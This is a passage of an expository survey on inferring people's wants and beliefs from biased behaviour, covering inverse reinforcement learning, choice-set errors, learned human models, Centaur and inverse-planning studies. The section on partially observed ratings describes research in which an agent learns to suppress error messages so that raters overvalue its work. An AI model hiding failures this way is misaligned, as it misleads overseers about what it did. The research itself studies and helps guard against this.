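Twelve people then played Lunar Lander. Like the pilots in the study by Hong and colleagues, they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. The internal dynamics that best explained their play were those of a slower game. Reddy and colleagues used these dynamics to assist the players. For every key press, the system inferred where the player expected to go and took the action that would actually lead there. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

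The players may not have believed that the game was slow. Somebody who knew its speed but reacted late would play much the same way, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version. The distinction matters little for a system that only has to help players land, but it would matter more for one meant to correct their beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also inferred only where players wanted to be next, which is far less than a full reward function, and their models of the game's dynamics had at most seven adjustable numbers.

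### Estimating wants and beliefs together

Often no task with known rewards is available, and the learner has to estimate rewards and beliefs from the same behaviour. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is difficult. A person will head for a place more often if it is worth more to them, but also if they overestimate their chances of getting there. To limit the second explanation, they add a prior on the person's beliefs T:

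P(T) ∝ exp(λ × Σ log T(s′ | s, a))

The sum is over every move in the data and its actual outcome. If λ is large, the learner strongly favours beliefs that would have predicted those outcomes. If λ is close to zero, the learner allows for the person believing almost anything. In the café example, a large λ would push p towards the share of days on which B is actually open.

Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on an expert who walks to the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid, where the whole reward lies. They expressed the inferred reward as shares that add up to 100%. With λ = 10, the corner and the two squares beside it received 89%. With a weak prior (λ = 0.001), they received only 39%, and squares much further away received some of the rest. The learner with the weak prior inferred that the expert expected to make diagonal moves towards the goal, which the rules forbid, and so it used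 false optimism to explain behaviour that was actually due to the reward.

This expert knew the rules, so a prior favouring accurate beliefs was bound to help. If the person were mistaken, a large λ would bring back the original error. Wei and colleagues leave the right prior for biased people to future work, and in cases like the café, no amount of observed behaviour could determine it. Their two methods also outscored earlier ones in six of nine tests with simulated robots, but those scores measure how well the learner controls the robot, not whether it found out what the demonstrator believed.

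### Beliefs that fade

People also hold false beliefs because they forget. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze that must look at an object in a room at the bottom and then walk to the arm containing the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. The agent plans as well as it can with this handicap:

- At θ = 0 it looks once and walks straight to the correct arm.
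- At θ = 0.4 it looks several times before it leaves.
- At θ = 0.7 it forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- At θ = 1 it doesn't bother with the room and guesses.

The agents all want the same thing, but an observer who assumed they had perfect memory might think that an agent that keeps going back to the room likes it, and that an agent that guesses doesn't care which arm it reaches.

To estimate θ, Zhu and colleagues simulated many versions of what the agent might remember for each of 11 candidate values, then gave more weight to the versions that predicted its next action. On average, this cut the error in the estimate by 90% within 45 steps. They also trained a simulated assistant that mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The experiments involved no people, and the method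 was given the agent's goal, the rules of the maze and the form that forgetting took, so θ was the only number it had to estimate about the agent's memory.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A user may rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the system used to write it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when RLHF treats such ratings as if the rater had seen everything. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what the system did and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational.

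In one of their examples, with simplified numbers, an AI agent tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The rater sees only a log. Success is worth 6, and a failure with error messages in the log is worth −2. The agent can also suppress the messages, which makes a failure worth −3 because the user doesn't know what went wrong. After such a failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, so they value it at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3.

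| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leave errors in the log | 2 | 2 |
| Suppress errors | 1.5 | 2.85 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to suppress errors. It would stop only if the rater thought that more than two thirds of silent logs hid a failure. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the agent's behaviour changed exactly where they had calculated it would.

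A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace unless the agent turns on a detailed log, which the user dislikes. If the rater assumes that no trace means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to turn on the log, which leaves the user worse off.

Lang and colleagues call the error-hiding *deceptive inflation*. The long log is a case of *overjustification*. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy more on average, and it looks better to them. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy less, but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

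They prove that one or both must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It follows from a simple identity for any policy:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller.

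### Correcting for what the rater believes

If engineers knew exactly what raters believed, they could remove the misspecification by putting those beliefs into the human model, but the values may still be unidentifiable. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. The ratings then determine only the weighted average of the values of the two kinds of success, which is 6. Both could be worth 6, or a success with suppressed errors could be worth 51 and a success without them 1, since 0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 1 = 6. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would suppress errors every time.

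The general result concerns the *return* G, the total discounted reward of a whole sequence of events. Each row of a matrix B corresponds to a possible observation and lists the probabilities the rater gives to every sequence after making that observation. With unlimited comparisons, the ratings determine B·G up to a constant. The learner therefore can't distinguish G from G + G′ if B·G′ = 0 and some reward function could produce G′. In the example, G′ adds 45 to one kind of success and subtracts 5 from the other.

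Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training failed. When they gave the learner the rater's true beliefs, it found the best policy in three of them. One of those successes was luck, because some ambiguity about the returns remained. They also constructed a case where a return function that fits the ratings perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary training does. If no ambiguity remains and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it, though the constant of proportionality can be large.

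Nobody judges a piece of work by assigning probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In a sequel, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The true value of an episode is the sum over features of

(how strongly the feature is present) × (how much the rater likes it)

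and the rating is the same sum with the strengths that the rater believes in. In an experiment that Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, raters watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Ordinary training rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. A learner that knows what the rater believed can credit the same rating to grasping.

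Lang and Forré prove when this is enough to recover every value. It is enough if the true features of each possible episode are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believes in after some observation. Suppose a rater values grasping at 3 and lifting at 5, but believes that a hand that grasps a ball always lifts it. The learner can infer only the total of 8 from the ratings, so it can't value an episode in which the hand grasps the ball and leaves it on the table. One video that the rater takes to show a grasp without a lift would supply the missing information, even if the rater is wrong about that video. The rater's beliefs therefore have to be varied and known to the learner, whether or not they are true.

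No engineer could list a rater's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if it still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, hoping that a linear map can translate these into the rater's features. They ran no experiments. Broadening the model to meet the first requirement also makes the second harder to meet, because the same ratings must rule out more possibilities.

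### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper, bigger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

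If the shopper noticed only the flashy bag, every reward function predicts the purchase with probability 1, so the purchase is no evidence of which bag they prefer. But a robot that assumes the shopper compared both bags will become more confident with every purchase that they prefer the flashy one, like an observer of the office worker who doesn't know that the canteen has run out of fruit.

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed options differ from the real ones, and by whether the best option across both sets is one the person really has. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot had ruled out as impossible, since the robot would detect those and could fall back on a safe behaviour. They generated 24 examples of each class in four simulated grids with patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot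 inferred from it how much the person disliked lava and minded each extra step. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Options the robot assumes | Does the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
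| All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

Some numbers are negative because a false assumption sometimes makes the robot more confident of the truth. The top two rows are exact opposites because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns every loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret in that case is zero, provided each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

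The bottom row is by far the worst because the person's choice may be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person has only two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set leaves out the other poor route but includes several shorter ones with less lava that the person can't take, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks. When the robot's set includes all the real options, it contains the routes that the person rejected as worse, and these limit the error in what the robot infers. The mean regret of 2.059 is high largely because of a few extreme cases, though. One had a regret of 24.7, while the median was 0 in every class.

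Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This makes the case in the bottom row less likely, but it can still cause errors. The peanut error belongs in the row above, because the robot assumed an option that the shopper didn't really have. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's set contained one extra route that avoided the lava. That route alone caused a regret of 0.666. The sets in the main experiment were also random, whereas real people tend to overlook particular kinds of options.

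### Whether the person is teaching

People sometimes act differently because they know a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who simply pursues a goal, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that teach the goal to a learner. In its example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic one always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both keep to the pavement.

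Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether grass is forbidden and sees the person on the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to 2/3 if the robot assumes a literal person, and to 1 if it assumes a pedagogic one. A robot that wrongly expects teaching can therefore become certain of something false because somebody happened to take the pavement, while one that fails to recognise teaching is only less sure than it could be.

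Milli and Dragan prove a general version for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Write H₀ for the literal person and H₁ for the pedagogic one, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that respond best to each. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. But R₁ is still at least as good as R₀ for people who fit the pedagogic model, so this result doesn't settle which robot to build.

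Data from 60 people favoured the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. In an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, these people had moved through grids in which each of three tile colours could be safe or lose them points. Some played only for themselves, and the others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn the learner's points as well. Milli and Dragan tested how often each robot could identify the correct reward function, out of eight, from the routes people took. The robot that modelled people as teaching did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were playing for themselves. It also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, even though its model of teaching had been tuned to these data, but that difference was not statistically significant.

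Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't always do it the way the model expects. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot was right 90% of the time and still outperformed the literal one. Real people must have differed from the model in other ways too, and the literal robot was more robust to those differences.

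A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' actions far better, but using it didn't improve the robot's guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better than another model and still infer rewards worse. Their example has nine demonstrations by people who each want one of two things. Some actions reveal which one the person wants, and one action is ambiguous. The model that predicts better assigns the nine actions four times the probability that the other model does, but it assigns a joint probability of only 0.125 to what the people actually wanted in all nine demonstrations, compared with 0.148 for the other model.

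The rival does better in this example because two of its errors happen to cancel. Both models start by assuming that the two wants are equally common, but in the data one is twice as common as the other. The better predictor correctly predicts that people with either want take the ambiguous action equally often, so seeing that action leaves its false prior unchanged. The rival wrongly links the action to the more common want, which offsets the error in its prior. With the correct prior, the better predictor would have reached 0.148 too, and the rival would have dropped to 0.128. An engineer who corrects one false assumption about people may therefore get a worse reward function until the others are also corrected.

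## Whether the human model can be learned from data

All the human models discussed so far were written down in advance by researchers, and each would be wrong about somebody. A neural network trained on enough behaviour might instead learn how people plan, including their biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

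### A planner that can be trained

Their network takes a map of an environment and a reward function, and returns a policy. Its layers imitate repeated Bellman updates, the calculation that Chan and colleagues modified by hand to produce biased planners. Here the modifications are learned in training, so the network can learn to plan badly in roughly the way the demonstrator does. The researchers can hold the reward fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward.

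Adjusting both at once runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that some planner fits the behaviour whatever the reward is. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which in practice means using one network for all of them. This still leaves the mirror image, a perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward. They tried two ways of excluding it:

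- **Known rewards.** The learner is given the true reward function in some environments. It trains the planner on those, freezes it, and uses it to infer the rewards in the others, much as Reddy and colleagues did with beliefs.
- **A near-perfect start.** The learner knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate simulated perfect planners and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. Then it adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

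The demonstrators were simulated walkers in 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One type of walker planned perfectly. The other five were naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners that were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators. The learner saw 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, and the version of the learner with known rewards got the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner collects when it pursues the inferred reward function.

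For a fair comparison, Shah and colleagues also trained the same network to imitate perfect or Boltzmann planners, then held its weights fixed. The averages below come from their results for the individual demonstrators.

| Human model | Six walkers without noise | Six walkers with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, perfect planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Fixed, Boltzmann | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
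| Learned, known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, near-perfect start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned, neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Averaged over all the walkers, learning the planner beat the better fixed assumption by about 10 percentage points with known rewards and 7 without. But these averages overstate how much it helped to learn the biases. Five of the six walkers without noise were biased, yet assuming that they planned perfectly worked just as well as learning how they planned. With noisy walkers, the Boltzmann assumption came within a point of the version with the near-perfect start, whose main advantage was that nobody had to know beforehand whether the walker was noisy. Learning with known rewards helped more, but nearly all of its gain over the Boltzmann assumption on noisy walkers came from the two hyperbolic discounters, where the score rose from about 76%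 to almost 99%.

The network itself also reduced performance. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the score for the perfect walker rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the version with known rewards. The exact calculation also beat both learned versions on every biased walker without noise, though it did so badly on several noisy ones that its overall average was 71.9%. Better networks would reduce this loss in performance. The task may also have been easy, since the score depended mostly on finding the most valuable square, and a biased walker who eventually reaches that square and stays there reveals its location.

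In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2020), Shah said he was surprised that known rewards had helped so little compared with the near-perfect start. This was probably because the version with known rewards began with an untrained planner, so it did not use the fact that most of the walkers planned quite well.

### What the learner still has to be told

Both versions rely on a normative assumption. In the version with known rewards, the assumption is in the labels, because someone has to state what the person wanted in thousands of tasks, and each statement also determines which actions were mistakes. The simulator supplied correct labels, but an engineer with a record of the office worker's lunches would have to choose them. If the engineer writes that the worker wants to stay healthy, the network learns that this worker plans badly around cake and allows for that in every other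 task. If the engineer writes that the worker wants to enjoy lunch, the network learns from the same record that the worker plans well.

The near-perfect start assumes that people mostly do what gets them what they want. That excludes the mirror image, but it can also lead the learner to mistake a steady weakness for part of the reward, because the learner first looks for rewards that would make a perfect planner behave this way and only afterwards adjusts the planner. Shah's example in the interview is somebody who wears a seatbelt and eats a lot of cake. If the learner assumes perfect planning, it will conclude that this person minds dying in a car crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Filan objected that people can care about living long and still eat some cake, and Shah agreed. To tell the weakness from the preference, the learner would need to know how much cake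 is too much.

Filan also pointed out that the strength of this assumption depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. With little further training, the planner stays near perfect, so most odd behaviour has to be explained by the reward. More training lets the planner drift further, so more of the behaviour may count as error. Shah agreed that penalising the planner for moving away from perfection would make the assumption easier to control. Someone would still have to choose the size of the penalty, and predictive accuracy is a poor guide for choosing it.

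### Predicting well with the wrong reward

Shah and colleagues tested how well each learned combination of planner and reward predicted the walkers' actions after the walls had moved. The version with neither extra assumption predicted best for all twelve walkers. It predicted 72% of the perfect walker's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-perfect start, yet the reward it inferred was practically useless. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the same walker's actions but collected 98% of the reward. Accuracy was low partly because several moves are often equally good. Still, choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing one of the worst reward functions. A learner that can adjust both the planner and the reward can compensate for an error in one with an error in the other in many ways.

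Steinhardt and Evans had warned of a related problem in a 2017 post, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal can easily bring it below 99%.

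To see this in probabilities, suppose the first model gives boring work a 99% chance every day. The second is correct about the goal but vague about the details, and gives whatever the person actually does a 94% chance every day. The probabilities of the whole record are then

enjoys boring tasks: 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037

wants the goal: 0.94¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0021

The false model fits almost twice as well. If a shortcut to the goal then opens up, this model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring work, and a helper who relied on the model might give them more of that work.

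Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal would also predict the details of the work better, and so would eventually be selected. They call this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words had predicted text better than models built on its grammatical structure.

Observing the person when a shortcut is available would expose the error, but more varied observations don't always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many circumstances, including hypothetical ones. But most people would think that an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments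 had misunderstood him. We base that judgement on experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily write it down as a formal assumption.

They conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value. Bob's case shows why it isn't sufficient, and another of their examples helps to explain why it isn't necessary. Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last possible day. A friend might know that she wants it done without being able to predict when she will start. After six idle days, a learner that allowed only for random noise assigned a high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she finally wrote it, the learner treated the whole episode as noise, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started.

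### Ten million choices

Predictors of human behaviour have improved a great deal since then. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training rewarded the model only for predicting those choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared. On average (geometric mean), Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did well with new cover stories, a gambling task with an unfamiliar number of options, and logic problems, none of which were in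 its training data.

Many of the transcripts begin by stating a goal, such as winning as many points as possible from two slot machines. We can call a choice there a mistake because the experimenter has said what participants should aim for. Other transcripts don't set a goal. For example, some experiments offer people a choice between payments at different times. A model trained on these can learn how many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but not whether their impatience is a weakness.

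Centaur can also predict well without being given the goal. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had done best, either deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order to always press J. Its predictions got worse but were still better than those of the cognitive models on all four. On two, its predictions were better even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of key presses. They suggest that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat or alternate their responses.

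Such patterns can predict much of what people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which one option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap halfway through. The rule that people usually repeat their last choice predicts most of what an adaptable player does and mainly misses the switch. But the rule doesn't take rewards into account, so it doesn't respond to the swap when it plays the game by itself. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

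The evidence on this is mixed. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play another gambling task, its winnings and tendency to explore were similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues later found that, on the same task, it didn't reproduce how people change their choices when they have more turns left.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how much its success reveals about human thought. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but even a good mechanism wouldn't necessarily separate wants from mistakes. In a case study by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively.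 With help from Centaur and another language model, the researchers found a simple formula that predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. It combines a count of the positive ratings with the opinion of the most reliable expert who distinguishes the products. Someone who follows the count against the best expert might be misjudging quality, or might like to own what most people approve of, and the formula fits both explanations.

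### Behaviour as code

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, deliberately leave out wants and beliefs. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and that we can predict what a pedestrian will do without knowing where they are going. In their method, ROTE, a language model takes a record of someone's actions and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to shorter programs and to those that fit the record, and combines the predictions of the most probable ones to predict what the person will do next.

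To test ROTE on people, the researchers asked 10 participants to act out routines in a grid world, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers and better than the other methods tested, including one that inferred goals and beliefs. It beat the observers on some repetitive routines, but the observers were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test suited ROTE because the experiment had participants follow scripts.

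Each program describes a policy, which doesn't determine the reward function. A pedestrian who waits for the light may be afraid of cars or of a fine, or may wait out of habit on an empty street. The same program describes all three, but only the last pedestrian might be grateful for a nudge to cross. Jha and colleagues say their work is only about predicting actions. They suggest that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, inferring a program amounts to inferring beliefs. They leave it to later research to test whether the programs resemble the way people think about each other. Even if they are right about beliefs, Bob's disposition to smoke isn't enough to show that he wants to.

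### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

Giving people tasks with known goals is the most direct way to learn what mistakes they make, provided that they adopt the goal they are given and make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different domains.

Filan mentions a trick from economics, paying people in lottery tickets, that doesn't require giving them a goal. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one, so they should be worth twice as much to anyone who wants to win, however they feel about money. But this assumes people weigh chances correctly, and misjudging chances is one of the biases the learner is supposed to find.

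People can also say which of their habits they regard as mistakes. In an online comment, Shah proposed that a bias, unlike a want, is something a person would be happy to get rid of. This fits a smoker who wishes the craving would go away, but a smoker in denial may say that he likes smoking and has no wish to stop. Using such reports therefore requires a model of when people are honest and know themselves, and that model can be wrong too. Steinhardt and Evans discuss a related proposal, to rely on choices that people make after taking their time, consulting experts or trying out the options. This assumes that careful decisions tend to be closer to what people really value, which seems plausible, although people can also talk themselves into things they don't value.

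Response times and brain scans provide evidence about how a person reaches a choice, but they don't directly show whether the choice reflects a want or a mistake. Binz and colleagues found that people tended to take longer over choices about which Centaur was more uncertain, and that the model's internal activity helped to predict brain activity in 94 people as they chose. Those people performed a task that *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses. A standard model of the task treats each choice as a mixture of planning ahead and repeating what was rewarded before, and scans might help to measure how much each process contributes. A researcher who then inferred wants by counting the planning as the person's real aim and the repetition as a lapse could be wrong, because someone who buys the same coffee every morning may be failing to plan or may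 enjoy not having to.

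## How people settle on one explanation of each other's behaviour

If someone buys the same coffee every morning, a friend would probably have a firm opinion about whether they do it out of habit or for pleasure. People form such opinions all day on very little evidence, and they often agree with each other. Inverse planning, in which the observer reasons back from actions to beliefs and desires, is an attempt to explain how they do this.

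### A student looks for lunch

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this walk thought he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared.

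Inverse planning gets to the same conclusion in four steps, shown here with simplified, invented numbers:

1. List what the student might want and believe. There are six ways to rank the trucks, and he may expect either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck in the far spot. That makes 12 combinations, and each starts with a probability of 8%. His favourite truck is worth 4 to him, the next 2 and the last 0.
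2. Assume a planner. The student is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, walking round the building costs him 1, walking back costs another 1, and he believes what he sees.
3. Work out how likely each combination makes each of his actions.
4. Multiply these probabilities by the starting probability, and divide by the total for all 12 combinations.

Four of the combinations come out as follows.

| Tastes, best first | Truck he expects | Probability of walking round | Probability of then going back | Final probability |
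|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.88 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.02 | 0.88 | 2% |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.02 | 0.998 | 2% |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.3% |

In the top row, the student expects 4 − 1 = 3 from walking round and 2 from eating Korean food at once. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 takes an option that is better by 1 about 88% of the time. The student in the second row has the same tastes but no reason to go and look, and the student in the bottom row has a reason to look but none to come back. The observer ends up with a *joint posterior*, a probability for each combination of want and belief, and so learns about both at once.

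The full model of Baker and colleagues follows the student step by step through a grid and keeps track of what is in his line of sight. For a single action, it calculates

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The situation is on the left because the observer may not know it either. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see the far spot can infer that a truck he likes better than the Korean one is parked there.

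### How closely the model matches observers

An earlier version left out beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (*Action understanding as inverse planning*, 2009) showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and stopped the animations at 99 points to ask which goal the alien was pursuing. A model in which each alien had one fixed goal correlated with people's average ratings at 0.82. Letting the alien occasionally change goals raised the correlation to 0.97.

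A crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96 because most of the paths were easy to interpret. It failed when an alien had walked round a wall instead of through a gap in it. The gap was the short way to goal B, so people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest step fitted both. The rule ignores earlier steps, so it gave the two goals about equal ratings.

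In another experiment, 23 people saw where an alien had gone and predicted its route from a new starting point. The model with changing goals scored 0.54, while one that let the alien visit a place on the way to its final goal scored 0.96. People seem to adjust their assumptions about goals to the task, and the researchers had to choose the right version of the model for each experiment.

The food-truck study also tested beliefs. Sixteen people watched the student's walks and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a path and had to infer where three hidden food carts stood. The table gives the correlations with people's average ratings.

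| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule based on movement alone | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the model made it worse at predicting judgements of desire and belief, which is good evidence that observers consider both effort and the possibility of false beliefs. The 0.91 for desires slightly overstates the model's accuracy. The walks fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions of the finer differences between walks were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desire. They also left out 5 of the 78 walks because these made no sense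 for a rational student, so the figures don't show how observers interpret somebody who seems to be acting irrationally.

### Sweets and electric shocks

People also infer preferences from single choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave students 47 cards, each showing some bags of sweets and which one somebody had taken. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X. The highest-ranked card showed somebody taking X alone and leaving a bag of four other sweets. A card showing somebody taking four sweets, including X, over a single sweet ranked much lower, since almost anyone would take four sweets over one.

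The model adds up the values of the sweets in each bag, assumes a Boltzmann chooser and applies Bayes' rule. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking. A simpler version, which used only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite, had a correlation of −0.51. In a worked example, somebody whose favourite is X takes it 59% of the time when there is one alternative and 42% when there are two. The simpler version therefore treats the choice from the smaller set as stronger evidence, when it is actually weaker, because it ignores how often people with other tastes would have made the same choice.

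About half of the students received the same cards with electric shocks in place of sweets, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. Their ranking was very different from the other students', because taking two sweets instead of one is unremarkable, but someone who takes two shocks instead of one presumably finds both bearable. The model, given negative values, still correlated with the average ranking at 0.90 or above. The choices on the cards were identical in both versions, so the students must have already known that sweets are pleasant and shocks are not.

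The students also agreed less about the shocks than about the sweets. On average, a student's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks, and Jern and colleagues found signs that different groups of students used different criteria. In a later experiment, they found that observers don't expect others to choose perfectly, which fits the Boltzmann assumption better than the assumption of a perfect planner.

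### What children assume

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that all these judgements rest on one idea, that people choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward after subtracting its cost. They argue that children reason this way from an early age, and report several experiments with puppets:

- A puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds concluded that it preferred crackers, although it had chosen each once.
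- One puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked them equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, five-year-olds picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried.
- Two puppets chose the same exotic fruit, and one said "yuck" after tasting it. Four-year-olds judged that this puppet hadn't known the fruit before.
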